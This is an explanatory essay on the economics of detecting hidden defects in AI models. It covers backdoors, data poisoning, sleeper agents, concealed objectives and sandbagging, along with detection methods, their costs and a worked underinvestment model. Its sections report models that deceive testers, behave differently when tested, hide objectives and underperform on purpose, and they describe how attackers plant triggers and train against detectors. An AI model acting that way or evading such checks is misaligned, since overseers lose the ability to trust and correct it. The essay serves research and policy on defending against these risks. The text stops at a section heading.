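# Why markets underinvest in detecting hidden defects in AI models, and what would change that

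## Hidden model defects and the economics of looking for them

A hidden defect in an AI model is a harmful property that normal use and ordinary tests do not reveal. A model with such a defect can pass its safety checks and then, in circumstances its testers never tried, do something that neither its makers nor its users would have accepted. Researchers have built tools to look for these defects, but looking costs money and delays products, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people who pay the searching firm nothing. Economists who study computer security have argued for 25 years that firms in this position will do too little. Liability rules, disclosure duties, insurance requirements and independent testing are all attempts to change firms' incentives.

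### Planted defects and unplanned ones

A *backdoor* is a hidden defect that someone planted in a model. It makes the model misbehave when a particular input or circumstance, called the *trigger*, appears. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models they called sleeper agents, which behaved helpfully until a cue such as the current year appeared in their instructions and then turned harmful. Kumar (2026) recounts in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that the models could pass standard safety evaluations and that the behaviour survived the safety training developers use to remove unwanted behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public rebuild of the experiment that uses one marker word as the trigger. The model repeats a line of hatred when a prompt opens with that word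 and otherwise responds as a polite assistant.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping chosen examples into its training data, a method called *data poisoning*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents did not work, but the number needed did not grow with the model, even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Gibberish is a mild harm, but the researchers also poisoned the later round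 of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The resulting model refused them unless the trigger was present.

Other hidden defects are unintended. Training can produce *deceptive behaviour*, in which a model misleads its testers or users. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. Training in one area can also have unplanned effects in others. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model that learned to give insecure coding advice and later produced unsafe instructions on unrelated subjects.

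Unplanned deception is hard to study because nobody knows what, if anything, a model is hiding. Researchers therefore train models to hide known behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Many of the models at first disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them further until they rarely did. The study shows that a model can hide an objective from its testers, but because the researchers planted the behaviours, it does not show how often ordinary training produces a hidden objective.

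The difference matters to legislators because it affects whom the law can pursue. Whoever planted a backdoor is a clear target, if they can be found, but when a model becomes deceptive without anyone planning it, there is only the developer, who may not have known.

### The chain along which a defect travels

Few AI products come from a single firm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, partner with or compete with one another in AI. The count does not capture private deals.

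*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a general language model, and the app's maker trains it further (*fine-tuning*) on data from two hospitals. Suppose a clinic buys the app. Its doctors are the users. The patient, who bought nothing from these firms, is a *third party* but gets the wrong dose if a defect garbles the summary.

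| Link | In the example | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The two hospitals, and the many websites behind the general model | Its own data, but not the model that others train on them |
| Developer (trains the model) | The language-model company | The weights, the training records and the model's behaviour; also the training data, though far too much to read |
| Adapting firm | The app's maker | Its own fine-tuning data and the model's answers; the weights only if the developer hands them over |
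| Deployer (puts the model to use) | The clinic | The app's behaviour in its own work, and whatever its suppliers disclose |
| User | The doctor | The answers on the screen |
| Third party | The patient | Usually nothing |

Hopkins and colleagues observe that a firm in this chain typically knows its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but seldom the whole network. The firm cannot work backwards from the product either. They compare the mixing of models and data to a blended soup, whose ingredients cannot be separated again like Lego bricks. A clinic that receives a bad summary cannot easily tell whether the fault came from the language model, the app's maker or a hospital's records. Adapting a model does not reliably remove its defects. The American standards agency NIST (2025) points to research in which backdoors persisted after a downstream firm had fine-tuned the model for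 its own purposes.

How much an outsider can see depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can run, alter or inspect them. Other models stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send and receive text over a network. Even a firm that adapts such a model may never hold a copy. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the base model and the computing, the adapting firm supplies data and expertise, and the result runs as a service.

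Publishing a model's weights lets a suspicious customer take the model apart, but it also lets an attacker plant a backdoor in a copy and offer it for download. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that they could plant one by altering a model's weights directly, which prompted TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. A developer that keeps its weights private can repair every customer's model at once, but it can also change the model overnight, so that last month's inspection no longer covers the model in use. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so buyers have a real choice between open and closed models.

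### Security as a problem of incentives

In May 2000, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson discussed with the economist Hal Varian why American banks spent less on security than British ones, although they bore more of the liability for card fraud. Varian thought this was a textbook case in economics, in which the law shielded British banks, so they grew careless and an epidemic of fraud followed. Anderson (2012) recounts the conversation in *Security Economics*. Varian wrote a newspaper column later that year, Anderson presented a paper in 2001, and Berkeley hosted the first workshop on the economics of information security in June 2002.

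In the 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that insecurity "is at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to technical shortcomings, contrary to the common view that security depends mainly on better technology, such as stronger access controls, firewalls and evaluation tools. Even good tools don't prevent security failures when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

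Anderson explained why in terms of microeconomics. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. In Varian's example, a computer owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect his own machine, but not even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. The patient in the clinic is in Amazon's position, exposed to harm that someone else would have to pay to prevent.

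*Information asymmetry* means that one side of a deal knows more about quality or risk than the other, as the seller of a used car does. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* adds a case that fits hidden defects better, in which the vendor does not know how secure its own product is. Buyers then have no reason to pay more for protection, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

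*Moral hazard* and *adverse selection* are easy to confuse. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss, like a driver who stops locking the car once it is insured. Adverse selection is the tendency of the worst risks or worst goods to crowd a market where insurers or buyers cannot tell them from better ones. If an insurer charges every AI developer the same premium, the careless ones will be the most eager to buy.

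All of these can lead to *underinvestment*. *Detection spending* is what a firm spends on looking for hidden defects, including staff, computing and delay. The firm underinvests if it stops before the point where one more dollar of detection prevents just one dollar of harm to society. Spending beyond that point costs more than the harm it prevents, so more detection isn't always better. In *Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2012) describe a power company that saves money by sending its control messages over the Internet. An outage would cost the company some revenue and its customers much more, so the company has reason to protect its system less than society would want.

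Moore and Anderson also describe a model in which a single defender may have reason to protect little even though he bears all of his own losses. Because he does not know which weak point an attacker will pick, it can be rational for him to wait for the attacks and then fix whatever failed.

### How a hidden defect differs from a software bug

Software companies often wait for defects to surface and then fix them. This approach is poorly suited to hidden defects because it depends on people noticing failures and on engineers then being able to find the faulty line and change it.

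Attackers and defenders both have to search for ordinary bugs. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one of them. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year finds thousands, but probably still misses the one the attacker found. A backdoor gives the attacker an even greater advantage, because the person who planted it already knows where it is.

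The defender, meanwhile, cannot review a model line by line like a program's code, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that mean little individually. NIST accepts that conventional vulnerability scanning helps with some risks in the AI supply chain, but says that finding a defect inside the model requires new methods.

Good behaviour under test is weak evidence too. Kumar built a small sleeper agent, a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. In the version he retrained most thoroughly, all five samples for 2024 had the hole and none of the five for 2023 did. Before any retraining, the model left the hole in 53% of its samples, regardless of the year. Five samples per year is very few, but a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have rated the sabotaged model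 safer than the original.

Real use may not expose the defect either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in agents, which are models that act by operating other software. When the backdoor is triggered, the agent takes an extra hidden action while the user sees the usual answer. A customer who never learns of the harm cannot complain, sue or switch suppliers over it, so the firm does not face the pressures that would normally push it to look harder for defects.

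### Questions for anyone choosing a remedy

A legislator, regulator, large buyer or insurer who wants developers to look harder for hidden defects has several questions to settle. The order matters because it makes little sense to punish a developer for missing a defect that no affordable test would have found.

1. What can current methods find in a model of this kind, and what does a search cost?
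2. How much harm would more detection prevent, and how much of that benefit would reach the firm that pays for it?
3. If buyers would be better off with a well-searched model, why do they not pay extra for one?
4. What does a developer stand to lose by finding something? Delay and repair bills are likely, and the finding may end up as evidence in a lawsuit.
5. Who along the chain should pay for harm? Should they pay only if they took less than reasonable care (*negligence*), or whatever care they took (*strict liability*)? And what if the firm at fault is *judgment-proof*, unable to pay the full damages and so indifferent to harm beyond that limit?
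6. Who has to tell whom about a defect, and does the law offer a *safe harbour*, protection for firms that meet stated conditions such as reporting what they found?
7. Would insurers make developers look harder, or would they stay away for fear of *correlated losses*, in which one defect in a popular model strikes many customers at once?
8. Should someone other than the developer do the testing, who should pay them, and which tools should firms share?
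9. Which of these measures reinforce one another, which get in each other's way, and what evidence would show that firms are in fact looking harder?

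## What detection can find and what it costs

Methods for finding hidden defects differ mainly in what the searcher needs. Some need the model's weights, some also need an earlier version that the searcher trusts, and a few need only the ability to send the model text. Nearly all published results come from models in which researchers planted defects.

### Comparing weights

A firm that fine-tunes a model changes its weights, and anyone who holds both versions can subtract one from the other. If the fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a trigger, the evidence is somewhere in the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses that difference to name a piece of the trigger without ever running the suspect model. The method works on tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model reads text:

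1. Subtract the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect. Call the change in one table of weights ΔW.
2. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the change acts on it. The measure is the length of the vector ΔW·*x*(*k*), where *x*(*k*) is the form in which the token reaches that layer of the model.
3. Repeat the measurement on at least five harmless fine-tunes of the same base. For each token, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation.
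4. Take each token's best score across the early layers and report the token that comes out on top.

The third step matters most. Two unrelated harmless fine-tunes rank the vocabulary in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78), so a high raw score mostly reflects the base model. In one test with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, which covered two architectures.

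Most inspectors would first want a yes-or-no answer. Khilar gets one by flagging any model whose top score exceeds the highest score among harmless models. This rule caught every backdoored model but flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the size typical of a clean model before comparing them, the rule still caught every backdoored model and no longer flagged the two clean ones. Six clean models are very few, but the result matters to scanner buyers because firms fine-tune with different settings, and a scanner tuned on one firm's models may give wrong results on another's.

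None of these models had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) likewise found weight analysis fast and cheap but much weaker on large models, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. An attacker can also evade the method. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the score down, the method did not identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The subtraction also hides any defect already in the base model.

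### Reading activations

While a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, these change with the prompt, so a trigger in the prompt can alter them in a detectable way.

Kumar looked for that trace in the sabotaged database-code model by comparing its activations with those of the original. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of the 2,500 test prompts where it was strongest. For one feature, all 125 of those prompts contained the trigger. This was a quarter of the 500 prompts with the trigger, the most that could be counted under this method. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features of this kind separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German. Both studies used prompts that the researchers knew contained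 the trigger, which an inspector would not have.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a detection method that needs less prior knowledge. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of sleeper agents, using generic pairs of prompts that gave no hint of the trigger. The probes scored above 99% at distinguishing imminent misbehaviour from normal operation, where guessing would score 50%. The paper cautions that other model families may not show the same signature, and that an attacker could train against a known probe. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a product in use than for checking a model before release.

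*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method for an inspector who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The inspector takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations differ.

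The disagreement also appears on related subjects. One of the test models responded to gushing about Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, and a plain remark about Hogwarts can also stand out in such a model. An inspector could therefore notice the subject without guessing the trigger. The researchers ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models and scored how well the top ten groups matched the trigger. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. When the researchers played an attacker who knew about the method, they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

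The output is a list of suspicious subjects, which a person still has to read and follow up. The researchers made sure the collection included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would, but that may not be true if the trigger is obscure enough.

### Searching for triggers

A third approach tries to recover the trigger by running the model. Blind guessing is impractical because a trigger can be any combination of several tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Khilar reports that one standard search technique recovered about 16% of triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, roughly the same share as random sentences did.

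Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for backdoor triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and they leak fragments of those examples when prompted with the markers that normally structure a chat. The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out recurring fragments, and tests whether each one draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough.

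Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the response varies, and the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models tested. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model files, so customers who can only access a model over a network cannot use it. It also depends on memorisation, but the activation-matching researchers found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

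Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that can work without a trusted earlier version of the model. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, looks for odd activations, and checks the output for commands such as a request to open a program. In a first set of eight models, it labelled all three backdoored ones "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". In a later set of 22, it caught four of five backdoored models and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. Because it labelled no model in either set clean, a buyer could use such a scanner to reject some models but not to approve any. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rule on these models, so results on new ones could be worse.

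Reese and colleagues judged trigger search arguably the most successful approach in their programme, especially as models grew. They still called large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Audits for a hidden objective

An auditor starts out suspecting that a model is hiding something and has to find out what. In a 2025 auditing game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that secretly exploited flaws in how its training was scored. Such games are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer cannot play again.

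Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for concealed behaviours in their 56 models. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if at least one of up to ten guesses at the end was correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model being tested then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

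The right tool can greatly improve detection. One model had a bias against AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool. Other tools made detection worse. One that pushed the model's activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those.

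The success rate also depended on how the model under investigation had been trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had the toughest training against confessing. Nobody knows which type a real hidden defect would resemble. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

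### Tests for deliberate underperformance

Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computers, and add safeguards if it can. If a model underperforms on purpose, which is known as *sandbagging*, it could go on sale with fewer safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models already have the abilities this requires, because they can recognise tests, adjust to them and imitate a weaker model.

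The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two sides. One side prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The other side had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and cleared one of the sandbaggers, concluding that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

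In a second phase, the searchers had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden ability, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The final score was still only two of five, although later analysis suggested that the team would have caught the other sandbagger with more time.

Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it before measuring a model's capabilities, which they can do without first deciding which models are sandbagging.

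These models were trained directly to underperform, which may make them harder to catch than a model that learned to do so by accident. The score is only a rough guide because the test involved one team and so few models. In 2026 the activation-matching researchers tried their method on a model that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless a trigger is present. They report that it detected the underperformance without any prior description of what to look for.

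### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 2% of models are defective, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, about 27%, are defective. Clean models are so numerous that a 5% false-alarm rate flags more of them than the scanner finds defective ones. Catching every defective model would raise the defective share of flagged models only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. The scan is still informative, since a model that passes has a 0.2% chance of being defective instead of 2%.

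The 2% is invented, because nobody knows the real share. False-alarm rates are almost as uncertain. The Microsoft test found no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be about one in five. For Khilar's six clean models, the upper limit is nearly 40%. To be 95% confident that a scanner's rate is below 1%, a tester would have to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. A regulator who wants to rely on a scanner could ask for such a test.

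After each false alarm, somebody has to examine a clean model. Taylor and colleagues' searchers spent 240 person-hours on five models and still got three of them wrong. At 48 hours per model, examining the 49 false alarms in the table would take 2,352 hours, more than a year of one person's work. Each examination also delays the product. Staff who find nothing behind three alarms out of four may stop taking alarms seriously.

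Some false alarms point to a real problem, however. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from the training data that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. A scanner that flags one may have found a hidden defect, even though nobody planted it.

### Whether more searching would be enough

Anderson bases a pessimistic argument on an imaginary program with a million bugs. The defender tests for 10,000 times as long as the attacker, but Anderson puts the chance that a year of testing finds the attacker's bug at only 10%. By his own numbers the chance is 1%, because the defender tests for ten million hours a year and each bug surfaces once in a billion hours. At that rate, the defender would need about 230 years for a 90% chance of finding any particular bug.

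The calculation assumes that bugs are very numerous and equally hard to find, and that testers find them at random. Anderson considers three ways the defender's disadvantage might shrink. First, only 1% of the bugs may be dangerous, but the attacker would then need a hundred times the effort, which is still far less than the defender's. Second, one repair may remove a whole class of bugs. Third, it may be possible to make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely.

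For planted backdoors, the second way out is the promising one. Microsoft's scanner looks for a weakness common to many backdoored models, so it doesn't have to find each trigger by chance. It found 36 of 41, which random prompting is unlikely to have done. Anderson's argument is therefore a strong one against paying for more hours of the same testing, but a much weaker one against paying for better methods. It applies best to unplanned defects, because these may be numerous and unrelated, and an attacker needs only one.

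The other argument is a mathematical proof. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the sabotaged model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

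How much the proof covers depends on what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the proof covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that digital signatures are secure. The bank then cannot feasibly find even one input on which the sabotaged and the honest model differ.
- If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only a few simple kinds of model, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

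*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the networks in the second case have a single layer, with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tried the construction on a real architecture. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but their cryptographic technique remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by showing that, for the networks it covers, no test can find the backdoor, however much computing power the tester has.

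All these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Someone who slips documents into the training data has much less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such an attacker can plant only a trigger that training can learn, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger. The proofs therefore matter most to someone who buys from an untrusted developer or downloads a copy that a stranger has altered. They apply much less to poisoned data, and they do not cover deception that nobody planned.

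A law requiring proof that a model has no backdoor would therefore demand something that testing cannot provide when the developer is the suspect. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss measures that do not depend on detection. A developer could prove that it carried out the agreed training honestly, including the choice of random numbers, but the proof would take considerably more computing than the training. This approach also suits only a customer who specifies the training and rents the computing. Or the user could add random noise to every input to mask the tiny changes that trigger a backdoor, although an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

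### What a search costs

| Method | What the searcher needs | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights, a trusted base model and at least five clean fine-tunes | Under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prepare a base model, reusable for every later suspect |
| Activation matching (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | Weights and a clean public model | About one short training run per suspect |
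| Trigger search (Microsoft) | Weights | No figure; requires running the model but not training it |
| Blind scan (Tanveer) | Weights | 6.6 to 145.6 seconds per model |
| AI investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Ability to send text; the best tool also bypasses the chat format | 25,000 tokens of the investigator's own output per run |
| Human search for sandbagging (Taylor and colleagues) | Weights and, in the second phase, permission to train the model | 240 person-hours for five models |

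Running the scanners takes little computing at the sizes tested. Some ways of comparing activations take more, and Khilar puts one at tens of hours of processor time. Access is a greater obstacle, because every scanner in the table needs the model's weights. If the model is closed, only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run one. Comparing weights also requires a base model that the searcher has reason to trust, which doesn't exist for a model trained from scratch.

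Skilled labour is probably the largest expense, since a person has to interpret what the tools find. The 240 hours exclude the time Taylor and colleagues' searchers spent preparing their methods. None of these studies gives a cost in money, and none reports what it costs to search a leading commercial model.

They also don't measure how long a search would delay a release. A team of three or four, the size Taylor and colleagues used, would take one and a half to two working weeks to put in 240 hours. The cost of that delay to the developer depends on its competitors as well as on the length of the search.

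## Measuring the gap between private and social gains from detection

A developer should base its spending on detection on all the harm a missed defect would do, but it will base it on only the part of that harm it would have to pay for. A hypothetical example makes it possible to calculate and compare the two levels of spending.

### An invented example

A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of containing a serious hidden defect. If nobody finds the defect before release, it will cause $5,000 million of harm:

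- $500 million to the developer, in repairs, refunds and lost business
- $1,500 million to its customers
- $3,000 million to third parties

None of these numbers comes from data. They are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

Spending *x* million dollars on detection finds the defect, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−x/5). The first $3.5 million finds the defect about half the time, and every further $3.5 million halves the chance of missing it. For simplicity, we assume that the search never raises a false alarm, takes no time, and leads to a free repair when it finds a defect. In reality, false alarms, delays, and repairs would cost the developer money and make it less willing to search.

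Someone who loses *L* million dollars if the defect gets through faces an expected cost of

x + 0.02 × L × e^(−x/5)

The first term is the spending. The second is the chance of a defect, times the loss, times the chance that the search misses it. It pays to keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

(0.02L/5) × e^(−x/5) = 1, so x = 5 ln(0.02L/5)

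If *L* is below $250 million (0.02*L* is below 5), even the first dollar spent prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the best amount to spend is zero.

| Whose losses count | L ($m) | Best spending ($m) | Chance of finding the defect | Expected harm left, to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 500 | 3.5 | 50% | 50.0 |
| The developer's and customers' | 2,000 | 10.4 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
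| Everyone's | 5,000 | 15.0 | 95% | 5.0 |

The developer underinvests by $11.5 million. Spending that much more would prevent $45 million of expected harm, a net gain to society of $33.5 million on one model. At the point where the developer stops, spending another dollar would prevent ten dollars of harm, of which the developer itself would bear only one.

Spending the full $15.0 million would raise the developer's own expected cost, including the spending, from $8.5 million to $15.5 million. Its decision to spend less is therefore not a miscalculation, and explaining the risk to its managers more clearly would not change it.

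### What makes the gap larger or smaller

As long as the developer spends anything, the gap in millions of dollars is 5 × ln(total harm ÷ the developer's own loss), which doesn't depend on the 2% chance of a defect. If the chance were 4%, the developer would spend $6.9 million and society would want it to spend $18.4 million, still a gap of $11.5 million. This helps regulators, because nobody knows how common hidden defects are. It's more important to know what share of the harm the developer would bear and how hard the search is.

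The difficulty of the search has a large effect. If detection is twice as hard, so that the 5 in the formula becomes 10, the best spending for society is $23.0 million, but the developer spends nothing. If detection is half as hard, the developer still spends $3.5 million but finds the defect 75% of the time. Better tools therefore help even if incentives stay the same, and poor tools can lead a developer to stop looking. Weight analysis has worked much less well on large models than on small ones, so developers may have the least incentive to search the models with the most users.

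### The Gordon-Loeb model

This example is a case of a general model from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They ask how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their notation, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds after the firm spends *z*. *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The firm's expected net benefit is

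[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and its best spending is the point where −S_z(z, v) × L = 1. Here S_z is the rate at which another dollar changes the chance of a breach. In the invented example, *v* is 0.02 and S is 0.02 × e^(−z/5).

The model is best known for a ceiling. A firm should never spend more than 1/e of its expected loss, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb prove this for two families of curves:

- S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1
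- S = v^(αz + 1), with α above 0

The invented example belongs to the second family, with α at about 0.051. The optimal spending, as a share of expected loss, is ln(y)/y, where y is 0.02L/5. This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when y equals e. The developer's optimal spending of $3.5 million is close to that maximum, at 35% of its own expected loss of $10 million, while society's $15.0 million is 15% of $100 million.

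A regulator could easily misuse the 37% ceiling. A developer that spends 35% of its own expected loss on detection looks diligent, but in the example that is only 3.5% of the expected loss to everyone. Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own loss, so a regulator can't use their ceiling to judge whether a firm does enough to protect other people.

The ceiling also depends, among other conditions, on the firm having no fixed costs to pay before its spending starts to work. Gordon and Loeb justify this by assuming that the firm already has some security staff. A developer without a detection team would have to hire one. In the example, searching at the best level saves the developer only $1.5 million compared with not searching, so it would not search at all if the start-up cost were higher than that. A search would save society $80 million, which could easily justify the start-up cost.

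Another condition is that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a 2% chance of losing $500 million just as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because few people would be risk-neutral about them, and they note that a risk-averse firm should spend more. If $3,000 million of harm to outsiders counts as a catastrophe, $15.0 million is too little for society to spend.

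The third condition is the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling holds for every curve with diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He constructed cases in which the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss, and close to 100% when he dropped one smoothness requirement. On these curves, enough spending removes the threat completely, so it can be worth spending nearly the whole expected loss.

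Willemson adds that there is no reason to think either of the original families describes a real threat. The same criticism applies to the curve in the example. Plotting a curve from real data would require repeated searches of similar models on different budgets. The two rounds of sandbagging searches by Taylor and colleagues come close, but the searchers gained both extra hours and permission to train the models, so the budget was not the only change.

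A regulator should be slow to condemn a firm that spends nothing, because that can be the firm's best choice. In the second family, the best spending first rises with the initial risk and then falls, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. In one of Gordon and Loeb's cases, with $400,000 at stake, a firm should spend nothing if the initial chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%.

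### Harm to others and free riding

The gap in the example comes entirely from the $4,500 million that falls on people other than the developer. The computer owner who would pay $100 to protect his own machine but not $1 to protect Amazon is making the same calculation. Anderson uses the $100 and $1 figures to illustrate a point made by Hal Varian. Varian's newspaper column *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) describes a real case in which vandals took over poorly protected university computers and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The universities found this a nuisance, but Yahoo and the other sites bore most of the cost, so a university that secured its network would have been paying mainly to protect them.

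If the model is open-weight, the customers who would suffer the harm can at least try to search for defects themselves. But suppose the $1,500 million loss is split equally among 1,000 customers, at $1.5 million each. Each has an expected loss of $30,000, far too little to justify a search. By the formula, a customer with less than $250 million at stake would spend nothing, while a single customer bearing the entire $1,500 million would spend $9.0 million. When harm is spread across many people, it may therefore be that none of them search, even if the total is very large.

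When a large customer does search, the developer may stop. Software testing can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and Anderson and Moore explain that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs then tends to do the work while the others free-ride. Suppose the single large customer spends its $9.0 million and tells the developer what it finds. Another dollar of searching would now save the developer only 33 cents, so the developer stops looking. Total spending is $9.0 million, which is better than $3.5 million but below the $10.4 million the two would choose together.

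### When other firms' carelessness spreads

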